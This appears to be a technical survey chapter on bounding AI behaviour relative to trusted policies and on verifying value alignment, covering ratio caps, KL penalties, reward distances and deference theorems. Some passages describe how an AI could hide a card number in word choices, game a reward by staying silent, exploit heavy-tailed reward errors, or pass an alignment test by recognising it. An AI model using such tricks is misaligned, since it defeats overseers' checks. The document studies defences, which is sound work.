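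Steps that are harmless on their own can add up to such a path. Suppose a trusted writer is equally likely to choose either of two synonyms at each of 67 places in a text. An AI that uses these choices to encode a secret stays within k = 2 at every place, and no single word is harmful. But the 67 choices together can encode a 20-digit card number, and the AI is about 10²⁰ times as likely as the writer to produce that exact text.

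Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, measured how loose the multiplied bound can be. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. From about 10,000 trial runs, they established that the trusted policy failed at most 0.9% of the time. They then trained a faster policy and capped its ratio to the trusted one at each step. With a cap of k, the failure rate is guaranteed to be at most 0.9% × k²¹, which reaches 100% at about k = 1.25. In 1,000 test runs at each setting, failures remained rare, and the upper limit on the failure rate estimated from those runs stayed near 2.5% even at k = 100. At k = 1.12, where the guarantee still limited failures to about 10%, the robot reached its goal only 2.1% sooner.

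One remedy is to cap the ratio for a complete plan instead of for each step, though the AI then has less freedom at each step. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead proposes handing control back to the trusted policy before the total expected harm can exceed a set limit. This avoids the multiplication but, unlike the ratio bound, requires a reliable model of how much harm the AI's actions will cause.

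### Setting the cap and choosing whom to trust

A filter can enforce the cap as the AI runs. When the AI proposes an action a, the filter accepts it with probability k · π₀(a)/π(a), or always if that number is above 1. If the filter rejects the action, a replacement is drawn from the trusted policy. Each action is then at most k + 1 times as likely as under the trusted policy, and the filter only has to examine the proposed action.

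Choosing k is harder, because people usually know what risk they will accept but not what ratio would produce it. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the cap on the ratio from a stated risk limit. They reweight records of the trusted policy's actions to estimate how often a more ambitious policy would break a rule. They start with the smallest cap and raise it until the estimate, plus a margin for error, reaches the limit. They point out that an agent can calculate how likely it is to take an action even when it can't predict how the world will respond.

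One test of the method used a small language model with 14 million parameters to search for high-scoring sequences in a simulation of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of the model's proposals were soon unusable. Some moderate caps gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee holds on average over situations, so it doesn't show that any one action is safe, and the method needs recalibrating if the mix of situations changes.

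People may also have several models and not know which to trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the ratio bound to this case. Its algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, then computes each model's probability of giving that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. Otherwise it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

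In each round, the chance of returning a given answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This cannot exceed the average for any s models, including the s safest. Over R rounds, the chance of an unsafe answer is therefore at most R times the average for the s safest models, however one defines "unsafe". Users don't have to know which models those are.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. With s = 2, the algorithm never returned one. It gave no answer to 37% of prompts when R was 1, and answered all of them when R was 4. The test was easy because the dishonest source gave its own picture a probability of one, and 30 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The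 method also needs honest models that often give the same answers. Two honest language models may phrase a long answer so differently that the algorithm almost always gives no answer.

### The penalty used in training language models

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit, based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the AI's own actions, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the AI's probability of taking an action and the trusted policy's. It is measured in *nats*. Capping the ratio at k guarantees a divergence of at most ln k, but a small divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. If an action has a probability of one in a million under the trusted policy, an AI that always takes it has a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 14 nats. A much smaller limit on divergence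 can still allow harm. With a limit of 0.083 nats, the AI can take that action 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as the trusted policy does. A ratio cap of about 1.09 would guarantee the same limit on divergence and would also keep the action's probability to at most 1.09 in a million.

In the standard method, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, explains, training maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. If β is the weight on the penalty, the best policy is proportional to

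π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β),

where R(a) is the reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an action can become up to e¹⁰ times as likely, or about 22,000 times. Bounded rewards thus imply a ratio cap, but a very loose one.

If rewards have no upper limit, the penalty may give no protection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that the training reward equals an answer's true value plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward by occasionally producing answers whose error is extremely high. It can do this while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference, and the true value of its answers is no higher than before. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true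 value, loosening the penalty does lead to better answers. The two open reward models the researchers tested looked light-tailed, though they doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

### When the trusted policy is itself an imitation

For language models, the reference is usually a network trained to predict human text, because nobody can compute how likely a human would be to write a given text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution can remove the protection people expect from a KL limit.

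An AI can be close to an imitator of a person without being close to the person. Suppose the person never takes some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches the person. By the usual training measure, KL(person‖imitator), the imitator is only 0.01 nats away. An AI that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL(AI‖imitator), but its KL(AI‖person) is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

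Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis, there is a rival that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens, and predicts reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. Data from before the event therefore leaves their relative weights unchanged. If the rival's program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the other's weight, and the AI can adopt the behaviour it predicts while diverging from the imitator by a total of about 14 nats. This total depends on how simply the event and the reward can be described, and not directly on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen. More data makes simple new events scarcer, but extremely slowly.

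A cap on the ratio of the AI's probability to the imitator's would be more reliable if it applied to the whole course of behaviour. With a cap of k = 100, the AI could take a course of action with a probability of at most one in ten thousand if the imitator gave it a probability of one in a million. The AI could still take that course of action even if the person being imitated never would. Separate caps on each step would also multiply, allowing a larger departure over the whole course.

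Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. One copy played a student. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Instead of the usual penalty on each token (a word or part of a word), the researchers limited the agent's total departure from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the scoring program rated as neutral, giving the teacher half the maximum reward. Establishing the silence early on used much of the 20 nats, but continuing it used very little. Another language model, GPT-3.5, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to this agent's in 89% of comparisons.

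With 10 nats, the agent behaved this way only some of the time. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) of the human conversations used in training had a teacher who did so, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a conversation, because the average per token can be small even when the behaviour changes completely. The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple behaviours, but not the claim that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple. Mixtral is also only a rough approximation of the ideal imitator in the theorem.

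Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks a human for help. If the true description of the person being imitated is among those hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. Any limit on the AI's departure from the imitator, whether a KL budget or a ratio cap, then also limits its departure from the person. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute this imitator. They thought a group of models might approximate it, but were reluctant to rely on that approximation where a catastrophe was possible.

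The consensus algorithm of 2025 applies a similar idea in practice. With s = 1, it also uses the lowest probability that any model gives an answer, but there is no guarantee that any of the models describes the person correctly. Other researchers have questioned the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar answers, and the resulting language model did better without the penalty than with it. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty led the language model to exploit errors in the scores. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, found that the usual objective makes a model's answers less varied whichever algorithm optimises it. With β = 0.1, for example, two answers that were equally likely at first end up at odds of about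 150 to 1 if their rewards differ by 0.5.

### The price of staying close

A guarantee of "at most k times the trusted policy's cost" is of little use if nobody knows that cost. If the trusted policy's disaster rate is really one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster 10% of the time. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million trials without a disaster. The data also have to come from the situations the AI will meet, since an expert who is careful in familiar cases may be careless in new ones.

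Limiting harm in this way also limits improvement. If the quality of the trusted policy's actions follows a bell curve, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses actions that are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than the trusted policy's. Reducing q to 0.0001 raises this only to 4.0, while the possible increase in harm grows from 100-fold to 10,000-fold.

The restriction is severe for an AI like Deep Blue. If a weaker trusted player would find a brilliant move once in 10,000 tries, an AI with k = 100 can play it at most 1% of the time, even if it has calculated that the move wins. A winning plan may need many such moves, and the AI could almost never carry it out if the cap applied to the plan as a whole. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation in their own proposal, which they expect to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best performance possible.

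## Testing whether an AI's policy serves the reference's values

Someone who wants Deep Blue to win has no reason to object to a brilliant move just because a trusted player would almost never make it. Brown and colleagues therefore judge an AI by a person's reward function rather than by the person's habits. Their condition, given earlier, limits the AI's regret to ε in every situation. If a win scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a program that wins from every winnable position has zero regret, even if its moves look strange.

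Unlike a cap on departures from a trusted policy, the guarantee covers only what the reward function scores. An AI with zero regret can still do any amount of damage to things the reward function leaves out.

### A driver's test

Brown and colleagues wanted a short set of questions that a person could put to any agent to find out whether its behaviour serves that person's values. The simplest version assumes that the person can write down their own reward function and that the agent is *rational*, meaning that it always chooses an action with the highest expected total reward by its own reward function. Researchers dispute whether trained networks meet this second assumption. The simplest version also assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same *features*, which are measurable aspects of an outcome.

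Suppose a booking AI compares trains on two features, time saved and money saved. The fast train has features (1, 0) and the cheap train (0, 1). A traveller with weights (2, 1) values the fast train at 2 and the cheap one at 1, so the traveller's best policy is always to book the fast train. The AI has its own weights, w₁ for time and w₂ for money, and the tester has to determine whether those weights will also lead the AI to book the fast train.

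The *consistent reward set* contains all the weights for which "always book the fast train" is an optimal policy. These are the pairs with w₁ ≥ w₂, including (1, 1) and (0, 0). An AI with either of those two pairs is indifferent between the trains, so it could always book the cheap one and still act optimally by its own scores. Belonging to the set therefore shows only that the AI might do what the traveller wants.

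The *aligned reward set* is stricter. It contains only reward functions for which every optimal policy is also optimal for the person. To prove that an AI belongs to it, Brown and colleagues use a region called the *aligned reward polytope*. For each situation s, each action a that is best for the person and each action b that is not, the AI's weights w must satisfy

w · (φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0.

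Here φ(s, a) lists the expected total of each feature after taking action a in state s and then following the person's best policy, with later amounts usually counting for less. Each inequality rules out half of the possible weights, and the polytope is the region that remains. The two trains give a single inequality, w₁ > w₂.

| AI's weights | Its value for the fast train | Its value for the cheap train | Result | Traveller's regret |
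|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | Pass | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | Fail | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Fail | 0 or 1, because the AI may book either |

The AI with weights (3, 1) gives time more weight, relative to money, than the traveller does. It passes because this difference never changes a booking, but it could if the choices changed. Suppose some routes also offer a saver ticket with features (0, 3). The traveller values it at 3 and prefers it to the fast train, which adds the inequality 3w₂ > w₁. The AI with weights (3, 1) is now indifferent between the two and fails, while one with weights (5, 2) passes both checks.

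Some choices add nothing to the test. If a route offers a ticket with features (0, 0.5), the traveller prefers the fast train, which requires w₁ > 0.5w₂. Any weights that satisfy the first two inequalities also satisfy this one, so the tester can drop the question. Removing such redundant inequalities makes a short test possible, even when the environment contains many situations.

The test is sound, but the polytope can also exclude AIs that would behave well. If a traveller likes two trains equally and a third one less, the inequalities require the AI to prefer both of the first two to the third. An AI that ranks the third train between the other two would always book one of the traveller's favourites, but it would fail the test.

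### What the tester has to ask

Under the assumptions above, Brown and colleagues' first theorem lets the tester verify alignment exactly with any of four kinds of question.

The most direct method is to ask for the agent's weights and check them against the inequalities. The second is to ask how the agent scores particular situations. Each score gives one equation in the unknown weights, so the tester needs as many situations as there are independent features, which is two for the trains. The third is to ask for values, meaning the total reward the agent expects from a situation or from an action taken there. The tester subtracts the value of what comes next from the value of an action to get the immediate reward, then proceeds as in the second method. The fourth is to ask which of two courses of events the agent prefers, with one question for each inequality that remains after trimming.

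All four depend on truthful answers about the agent's values. Nobody can read a list of reward weights off a trained language model, and a model that recognises a test might give the answers it needs to pass.

Judging the agent by what it does would be safer, but Brown and colleagues prove that sampled actions cannot establish exact alignment. For example, if the indifferent AI with weights (1, 1) chooses by tossing a coin, it has about one chance in a thousand of booking the fast train ten times in a row. More observations make such a run less likely but never impossible, so a tester who can only watch can make only a statistical claim.

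### Two environments in place of infinitely many

Passing a test in one environment shows alignment only for the choices that arise there, as the saver ticket illustrated. Brown and colleagues' second theorem shows that a tester who can design environments needs only two to verify alignment, exactly or to within ε, across an infinite family of environments. The tester must see the agent's whole policy in both.

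A few environments can reveal a lot about an agent's values if they make the agent choose between lotteries. Suppose a person scores the best possible situation 1, the worst 0 and some situation s 0.6. In the first environment, the agent chooses between s and a lottery with a 65% chance of the best situation and a 35% chance of the worst. In the second, the lottery's chances are 55% and 45%. If the agent strictly prefers the first lottery to s, and s to the second lottery, then s must lie between 0.55 and 0.65 on the agent's own scale from worst (0) to best (1).

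With one such choice for every situation, the two environments determine the agent's entire reward function to within 0.05. That limits its regret in any other environment built from the same situations. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before, the agent misjudges the total value of any policy by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Its regret is therefore at most 1, out of a possible 10, since it may overrate its own policy and underrate the best one by up to 0.5 each.

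The figure of two slightly understates the difficulty of testing, because observing a whole policy means observing the agent's decision in every situation, and real systems face too many situations to list. The tester also needs to control the probabilities in the constructed environments, and the agent has to treat those probabilities as real.

### Gridworlds, driving and a replication

Brown and colleagues tried their tests in gridworlds, which are simulated grids where an agent moves between squares and collects rewards that depend on each square's features. These worlds are small enough for researchers to compute the best policy exactly, so they know which agents are aligned and can count a test's mistakes. Brown and colleagues also tried rules of thumb for cases in which the tester sees only the agent's actions. One rule is to ask what the agent would do in critical situations, where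 a wrong action is far worse than the right one. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous errors, but it cannot prove alignment, because the agent may go wrong in a situation the tester skipped.

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) repeated the gridworld study in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilding the software from scratch with some help from the original code. They also gave the agents more actions and used rewards that were non-linear in the features. They report that the tests were highly accurate with few questions, rarely passing misaligned agents or failing aligned ones. The result for non-linear rewards is encouraging because the original theorem does not cover them, but it comes only from small simulated grids.

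The second setting was a driving simulator, in which positions and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list every situation. With simulated humans, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people, accuracy fell to 72%. Unlike simulated humans, who answer according to an exact reward function, real people have no such function to consult, so the tester has to infer one from answers that may be inconsistent.

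That inference can go wrong systematically. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that people value some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to, and that common reward-learning methods do not separate the two. These methods tend to give a situation a high reward if a person expects good things to follow from it, even when the situation itself is worth nothing to them. For example, a traveller might rate "holding a ticket" highly because it leads to a journey. An AI that takes this rating as a reward could keep buying tickets without booking a seat on any train. If the tester also uses this mistaken reward function to represent the reference's values, the AI will pass with zero regret.

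### Measuring the distance between reward functions

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how far apart two sets of values are. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that training an agent on the learned reward function and watching what it does can also mislead. Suppose a person prefers place A to B and B to C, and the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the person wants, so its behaviour looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the place the person likes least.

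Gleave and colleagues compare the reward functions directly, with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Two reward functions can have very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour, and EPIC ignores two such differences. The first is scale, since doubling every reward changes no decision. The second is *potential shaping*, which gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and adds

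γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to each later step. Along any path, the number added on arriving at a situation cancels the one subtracted on leaving it. All that remains is −Φ of the starting point, which the agent cannot change.

EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form without shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of moves, and the distance is

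√((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent reward functions are at distance 0 and exactly opposite ones at distance 1. In the example, suppose the person's rewards for arriving at A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and the agent's are 3, 1 and 2. If the sample covers the three places equally, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. The comparison reveals their disagreement about B and C, which stayed hidden while A was open.

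Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that acts optimally on the second reward function has a regret, by the first, of at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the first function's rewards, and K depends on how well the sample covers the moves that the two optimal policies make. The bound also applies in environments that the agent has never met, so long as the sample covers the moves made there.

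The bound can be very loose in practice. A grid of 25 squares with four possible moves has 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 combinations of starting square, move and destination, and K can be as large as 2,500 if the sample covers them equally. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, with ‖R‖ = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can have a regret above 20, so with K = 2,500 the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.00005. If each move from a given square always leads to the same destination, only 100 of the combinations can occur. Sampling only those lowers K to 100 and raises the threshold to 0.00125.

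The choice of sample causes another problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function on moves unlike any in its training data, where the function's scores may be inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses knowledge of how the environment works to focus on more realistic moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies the case where only a few of the possible moves have been sampled.

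### Bounds in both directions

EPIC gives an upper limit on regret but no lower limit, so two reward functions can be far apart by EPIC even when using one in place of the other would do no harm. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) constructs a family of distances with both limits. A STARC distance first removes two harmless differences between the functions, which are potential shaping and how each function spreads a reward over the possible results of an action. For example, a 50% chance of a reward of 10 is equivalent to a guaranteed reward of 5. The STARC distance then rescales both functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

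For a traveller who repeatedly faces the same choice of two trains, one such distance can be calculated by subtracting the average reward from each reward, dividing the results by their Euclidean length, and measuring the distance between the traveller's scaled rewards and the AI's. The traveller's rewards of 2 and 1 become 0.71 and −0.71. The AI that passed the driver's test has rewards of 3 and 1, which become the same numbers, so its distance is 0. The AI with weights (1, 2) has these numbers with their signs reversed and is at distance 2, the maximum. For the AI with weights (1, 1), both rewards become 0 after the subtraction, so its distance is 1.

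Skalse and colleagues also ask for more than the driver's test does. They consider any two policies π₁ and π₂ such that the AI's reward function rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. If J₁ is a policy's expected total reward by the person's function, and d the STARC distance, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs the person at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d,

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two reward functions. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies for the person, so the bound measures the loss as a share of everything at stake.

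This covers an AI that improves by its own standards without reaching its optimum. In the three-places example, suppose the agent starts by going to A and B half the time each. Its own rewards of 3 and 1 average 2, the same as it would get by always going to C, so it loses nothing by switching to C. The switch lowers the person's average from 2.5 to 1, a drop of three-quarters of the gap between best and worst. This agent would pass a driver's test in a world where A is always open, because its optimal policy is correct.

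Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the distance is large, there are two policies for which following the AI's preference would lose the person a correspondingly large share. A distance of zero means that the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by limited factors, which leaves little room for a fundamentally better one. The proofs assume finitely many situations and actions. They show that a suitable constant U exists but don't give its value, so a numerical guarantee requires working out U for the environment in question.

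Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 situations and four actions. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance built with the same measure of size. A STARC distance with a different measure of size reached 0.873.

The results are less reassuring for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where the distances had to be estimated from samples. A reward function that differed from the true one only by potential shaping should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true one. This order is right, so the method can still help a developer pick the best of several learned reward functions. As a verification test, however, it would reject a perfect reward function, because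 random errors in the samples all push the estimate upwards.

### Applying the idea to language models

A language model has no list of reward weights to inspect, so a tester has to infer its reward function from its text. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from an original model and one from a version improved by further training. They assume that the improved model's reward for a text is a weighted sum of features, and look for weights that score its answers higher than the original's. Many sets of weights fit, as in the consistent reward set, so the method produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single estimate. The distribution narrows with each new batch of pairs.

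The researchers knew the right answer because they had trained the improved models themselves, rewarding them for text that a separate classifier rated as non-toxic. Before training, about 12% to 26% of continuations of risky prompts were toxic; afterwards, the rate was 2% or below for most models. The inferred rewards identified the improved model's answer in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. When the training had rewarded helpfulness instead, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

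They then trained the original model on the inferred reward and measured its toxicity, which is close to a direct test of regret. With the reward inferred from the first batch alone, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards inferred from the second batch onwards, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. A reward function can therefore explain much of a model's behaviour and still give bad results when a model is trained to maximise it.

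An auditor could also use the spread of the distribution to find prompts on which the inferred values are unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected answers. Toxicity scores ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one only 55% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance. Uncertainty about the inferred reward did so 86% to 88% of the time.

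None of this provides the guarantee that Brown and colleagues prove for their rational agents. A narrow distribution shows that only a small range of weights fits the data well, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, and the data cannot establish that assumption. The features were a network's internal summaries of the text, which people may be unable to relate to their own values. The models were also small by 2026 standards, their answers were about 20 tokens long, and they were not tested on long tasks, in which one action changes the choices available later.

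Those tasks matter more as companies deploy language models as *agents*, which use tools and take many steps. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) argues that an agent's values can differ from those of the language model inside it. Its 4,335 tasks, set in 394 simulated environments, each force a choice between conflicting values, and together they cover 332 dimensions of value. The benchmark records which value an agent favours but does not estimate how much any particular person would lose by that choice, so its scores do not measure regret. Its argument is still relevant to where to apply a regret test, because regret is a property of a policy, and the same model can follow one policy in a chat window and another when its software lets it send emails or spend money. A pass in chat would not carry over to the model's use as an agent unless the test had covered the choices that arise there.

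## When the reference should let the AI decide

Regret measures how far an AI's choices fall short of the best possible ones, but someone deciding whether to use the AI needs to compare its choices with their own. If a booking AI has a regret of 2 points per trip, and the traveller would have a regret of 3 because they know less about delays, the traveller gains by handing the bookings over. On this view, an AI is aligned with a principal to the extent that the principal should prefer the AI's decision to their own. The principal doesn't have to foresee the decision, just as someone who wants to win a chess game can let Deep Blue choose the moves without being able to predict them.

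The main theorems come from philosophers who study when to defer to experts. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to give them power of attorney, so that for any decision, one would rather have it based on the expert's opinions than on one's own. They assume that the expert's opinions serve the principal's goals, so the expert and the principal can differ only in what they believe.

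### Why copying the expert's opinions is the wrong test

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI, starting with a case that has two possible states. To illustrate the paper's numbers, suppose the railway will either run tomorrow's fast train or cancel it. The traveller thinks each equally likely and must book either the train or a coach. The right booking gains 1 point and the wrong one loses 1, so the traveller expects 0 from either.

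If the railway is going to cancel the train, the AI gives cancellation a probability of 0.8. If the train is going to run, the AI gives that a probability of 0.9. Either way it makes the right booking, so the traveller can expect exactly 1 from delegating. The AI's own expectation for its booking is lower, at 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, because it is never certain.

The best-known rule for deferring to experts, *Reflection*, does not fit this case. It requires a principal who learns an expert's probabilities to adopt them:

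π( · | P = ρ) = ρ,

where π stands for the principal's probabilities, P for the expert's, whatever they are, and ρ for one particular set that the expert might have. But a traveller who learns that the AI gives cancellation a probability of 0.8 can work out that the railway is going to cancel, because the AI gives that figure in no other case. The traveller should then be certain, and so breaks the rule, even though delegating is plainly the right choice.

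The problem arises because this AI is *modest*, meaning that it is not certain that its probabilities are the expert's. It gives some probability to the other state, in which its probabilities would be different, so in effect it is unsure what it believes. Dorst and colleagues show that the problem is general. Once a principal supposes that a certain set of opinions is the expert's, they are certain that the expert holds those opinions, while a modest expert who holds them is not. The principal therefore cannot adopt all of the expert's opinions without contradiction.

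*New Reflection* repairs this by having the principal adopt the opinions the expert would hold after learning what its own opinions were:

π( · | P = ρ) = ρ( · | P = ρ).

The traveller now satisfies the rule, because an AI that learned it had given cancellation 0.8 would become certain of cancellation too.

The new rule also permits deference to an AI that is always wrong. Suppose the AI instead gives cancellation a probability of only 0.2 when the railway is going to cancel, and gives running only 0.1 when the train is going to run. This AI would also become certain of the truth if it learned its own probabilities, so the traveller still satisfies New Reflection. But the AI books using the probabilities it actually has, so it books the train when the railway cancels and the coach when the train runs, and the traveller loses 1 every time. Dorst and colleagues, who use a similar example, call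 this an *anti-expert*.

### Total trust

They propose a condition that lies between the two rules. A principal has *total trust* in an AI if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t,

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E(X) is the AI's expectation of X. In words, whenever the principal learns that the AI expects X to be at least t, the principal also expects X to be at least t.

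To test the two AIs for total trust, let X be 1 if the railway cancels and 0 if it doesn't, so that an AI's expectation of X is its probability of cancellation. The accurate AI's probability is at least 0.5 only when the railway is going to cancel. A traveller who learns that the AI's probability is this high therefore raises their own to 1, which meets the 0.5 threshold. The reversed AI gives cancellation a probability of at least 0.5 only when the train is going to run, so learning this lowers the traveller's probability to 0, which violates total trust.

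| | Accurate AI | Reversed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives the true state | 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.2 or 0.1 |
| Does the traveller satisfy Reflection? | No | No |
| Does the traveller satisfy New Reflection? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the traveller have total trust? | Yes | No |
| Traveller's result from delegating | 1 | −1 |

Total trust leaves room for modesty because it requires the principal's estimate to be at least t. A modest AI may not know that its own estimate is high, and learning this could raise the estimate further. The principal does know it, so the principal's estimate can be above t without breaking the rule.

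The condition has to cover every quantity, not only the probabilities of events. Dorst had earlier conjectured that a version limited to events, including conditional probabilities, would be enough, but a case with three states refutes this. The principal gives the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet gains 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert always accepts the bet, because the expert's probabilities give it an expected gain of 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the state. By the principal's own probabilities, the bet has an expected loss of 0.26. Yet the principal satisfies the weaker condition for every event, so checking an AI's probabilities one event at a time can miss a decision that the principal would rather not hand over.

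### Why total trust and delegation are equivalent

The central theorem states that a principal has total trust in an expert with the same goals if and only if, for every possible decision, the principal expects to do at least as well by delegating it as by making it themselves. The proof shows that if either condition fails, so does the other.

Total trust fails if, for example, the principal would expect an investment to return only 8 after learning that the AI expected it to return at least 10. Suppose the AI chooses for the principal between this investment and a fixed payment just below 10, close enough that none of the AI's possible estimates falls between the payment and 10. The AI chooses the investment whenever it expects a return of at least 10, and the payment otherwise. In the cases where the AI chooses the investment, the principal expects it to return only 8. The principal would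 therefore expect to do better by taking the payment every time, so delegation fails for this decision.

The other direction uses the fact that a modest AI can be unsure which option it will choose. Suppose the principal totally trusts the AI but expects to gain by fixing some option in advance instead of delegating. Then in at least one state the AI must also expect a gain from fixing an option in place of its own choice, since otherwise a principal with total trust would expect none. Find the state and the option for which the AI's expected gain is largest, and call that gain g. The option must be the AI's favourite in that state, and in every other state where the AI expects g from fixing it, because a better option would have a larger expected gain. The AI therefore chooses the option in all these states, so fixing it in advance gains nothing. A principal who learned that the AI expected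 a gain of at least g from fixing this option would therefore expect a gain of 0, which contradicts total trust.

According to a second theorem, a principal has total trust in an expert about some quantity if and only if they expect the expert's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if everyone expects their own estimate to score better on it than any other fixed estimate, so nobody expects to gain by misstating their estimate.

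A better score on a benchmark that uses one measure of accuracy doesn't justify delegating every decision to an AI. Suppose a mechanic thinks a part has a 20% chance of being faulty, with two kinds of fault equally likely. An AI identifies any real fault with certainty, but gives a sound part a 40% chance of being faulty. The mechanic's expected squared error on whether there is a fault is 0.16, and the AI's is 0.128. Dorst and colleagues report that with these probabilities the AI has the smaller expected squared error on every quantity. Now suppose a repair plan costs 0.3 and is worth 1 if the part is faulty. The AI always buys it, because it never puts the chance of a fault below 40%, so the mechanic expects to lose 0.1 by letting it decide.

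Dorst and colleagues also give a test for whether an expert deserves total trust. The principal's probabilities must be an average of the probabilities the expert might have. The mechanic's AI fails this condition because no average of 40% and 100% is 20%. Each set of probabilities the expert might have must also be an average of the other sets the expert considers possible and what the expert would think after learning that this set was its own. Their proofs assume finitely many states, though researchers have extended total trust to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them the longer they run.

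### When the AI's values differ

An AI may have good beliefs and still want something different from what the principal wants. Herrmann and colleagues therefore give the two separate utility functions, which score outcomes as a reward function does. They assume that both maximise expected utility, though researchers dispute whether neural networks do. Their main theorem also assumes *clarity*, meaning the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values. The AI in the train example is unsure of its own beliefs, so the theorem does not apply to it.

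For an AI with clarity, the principal prefers delegation on every decision if and only if the following holds for any two acts a and b, whatever beliefs and values the AI turns out to have:

if E_π[u(a) | the AI's beliefs and values] > E_π[u(b) | the AI's beliefs and values], then E[v(a)] > E[v(b)].

Here u is the principal's utility function, v is the AI's, and the expectations after "then" are the AI's own. Once the principal has learned the AI's beliefs and values, the AI must share every strict preference the principal then has. The theorem also requires that if the AI considers one event more probable than another, the informed principal considers the first at least as probable as the second.

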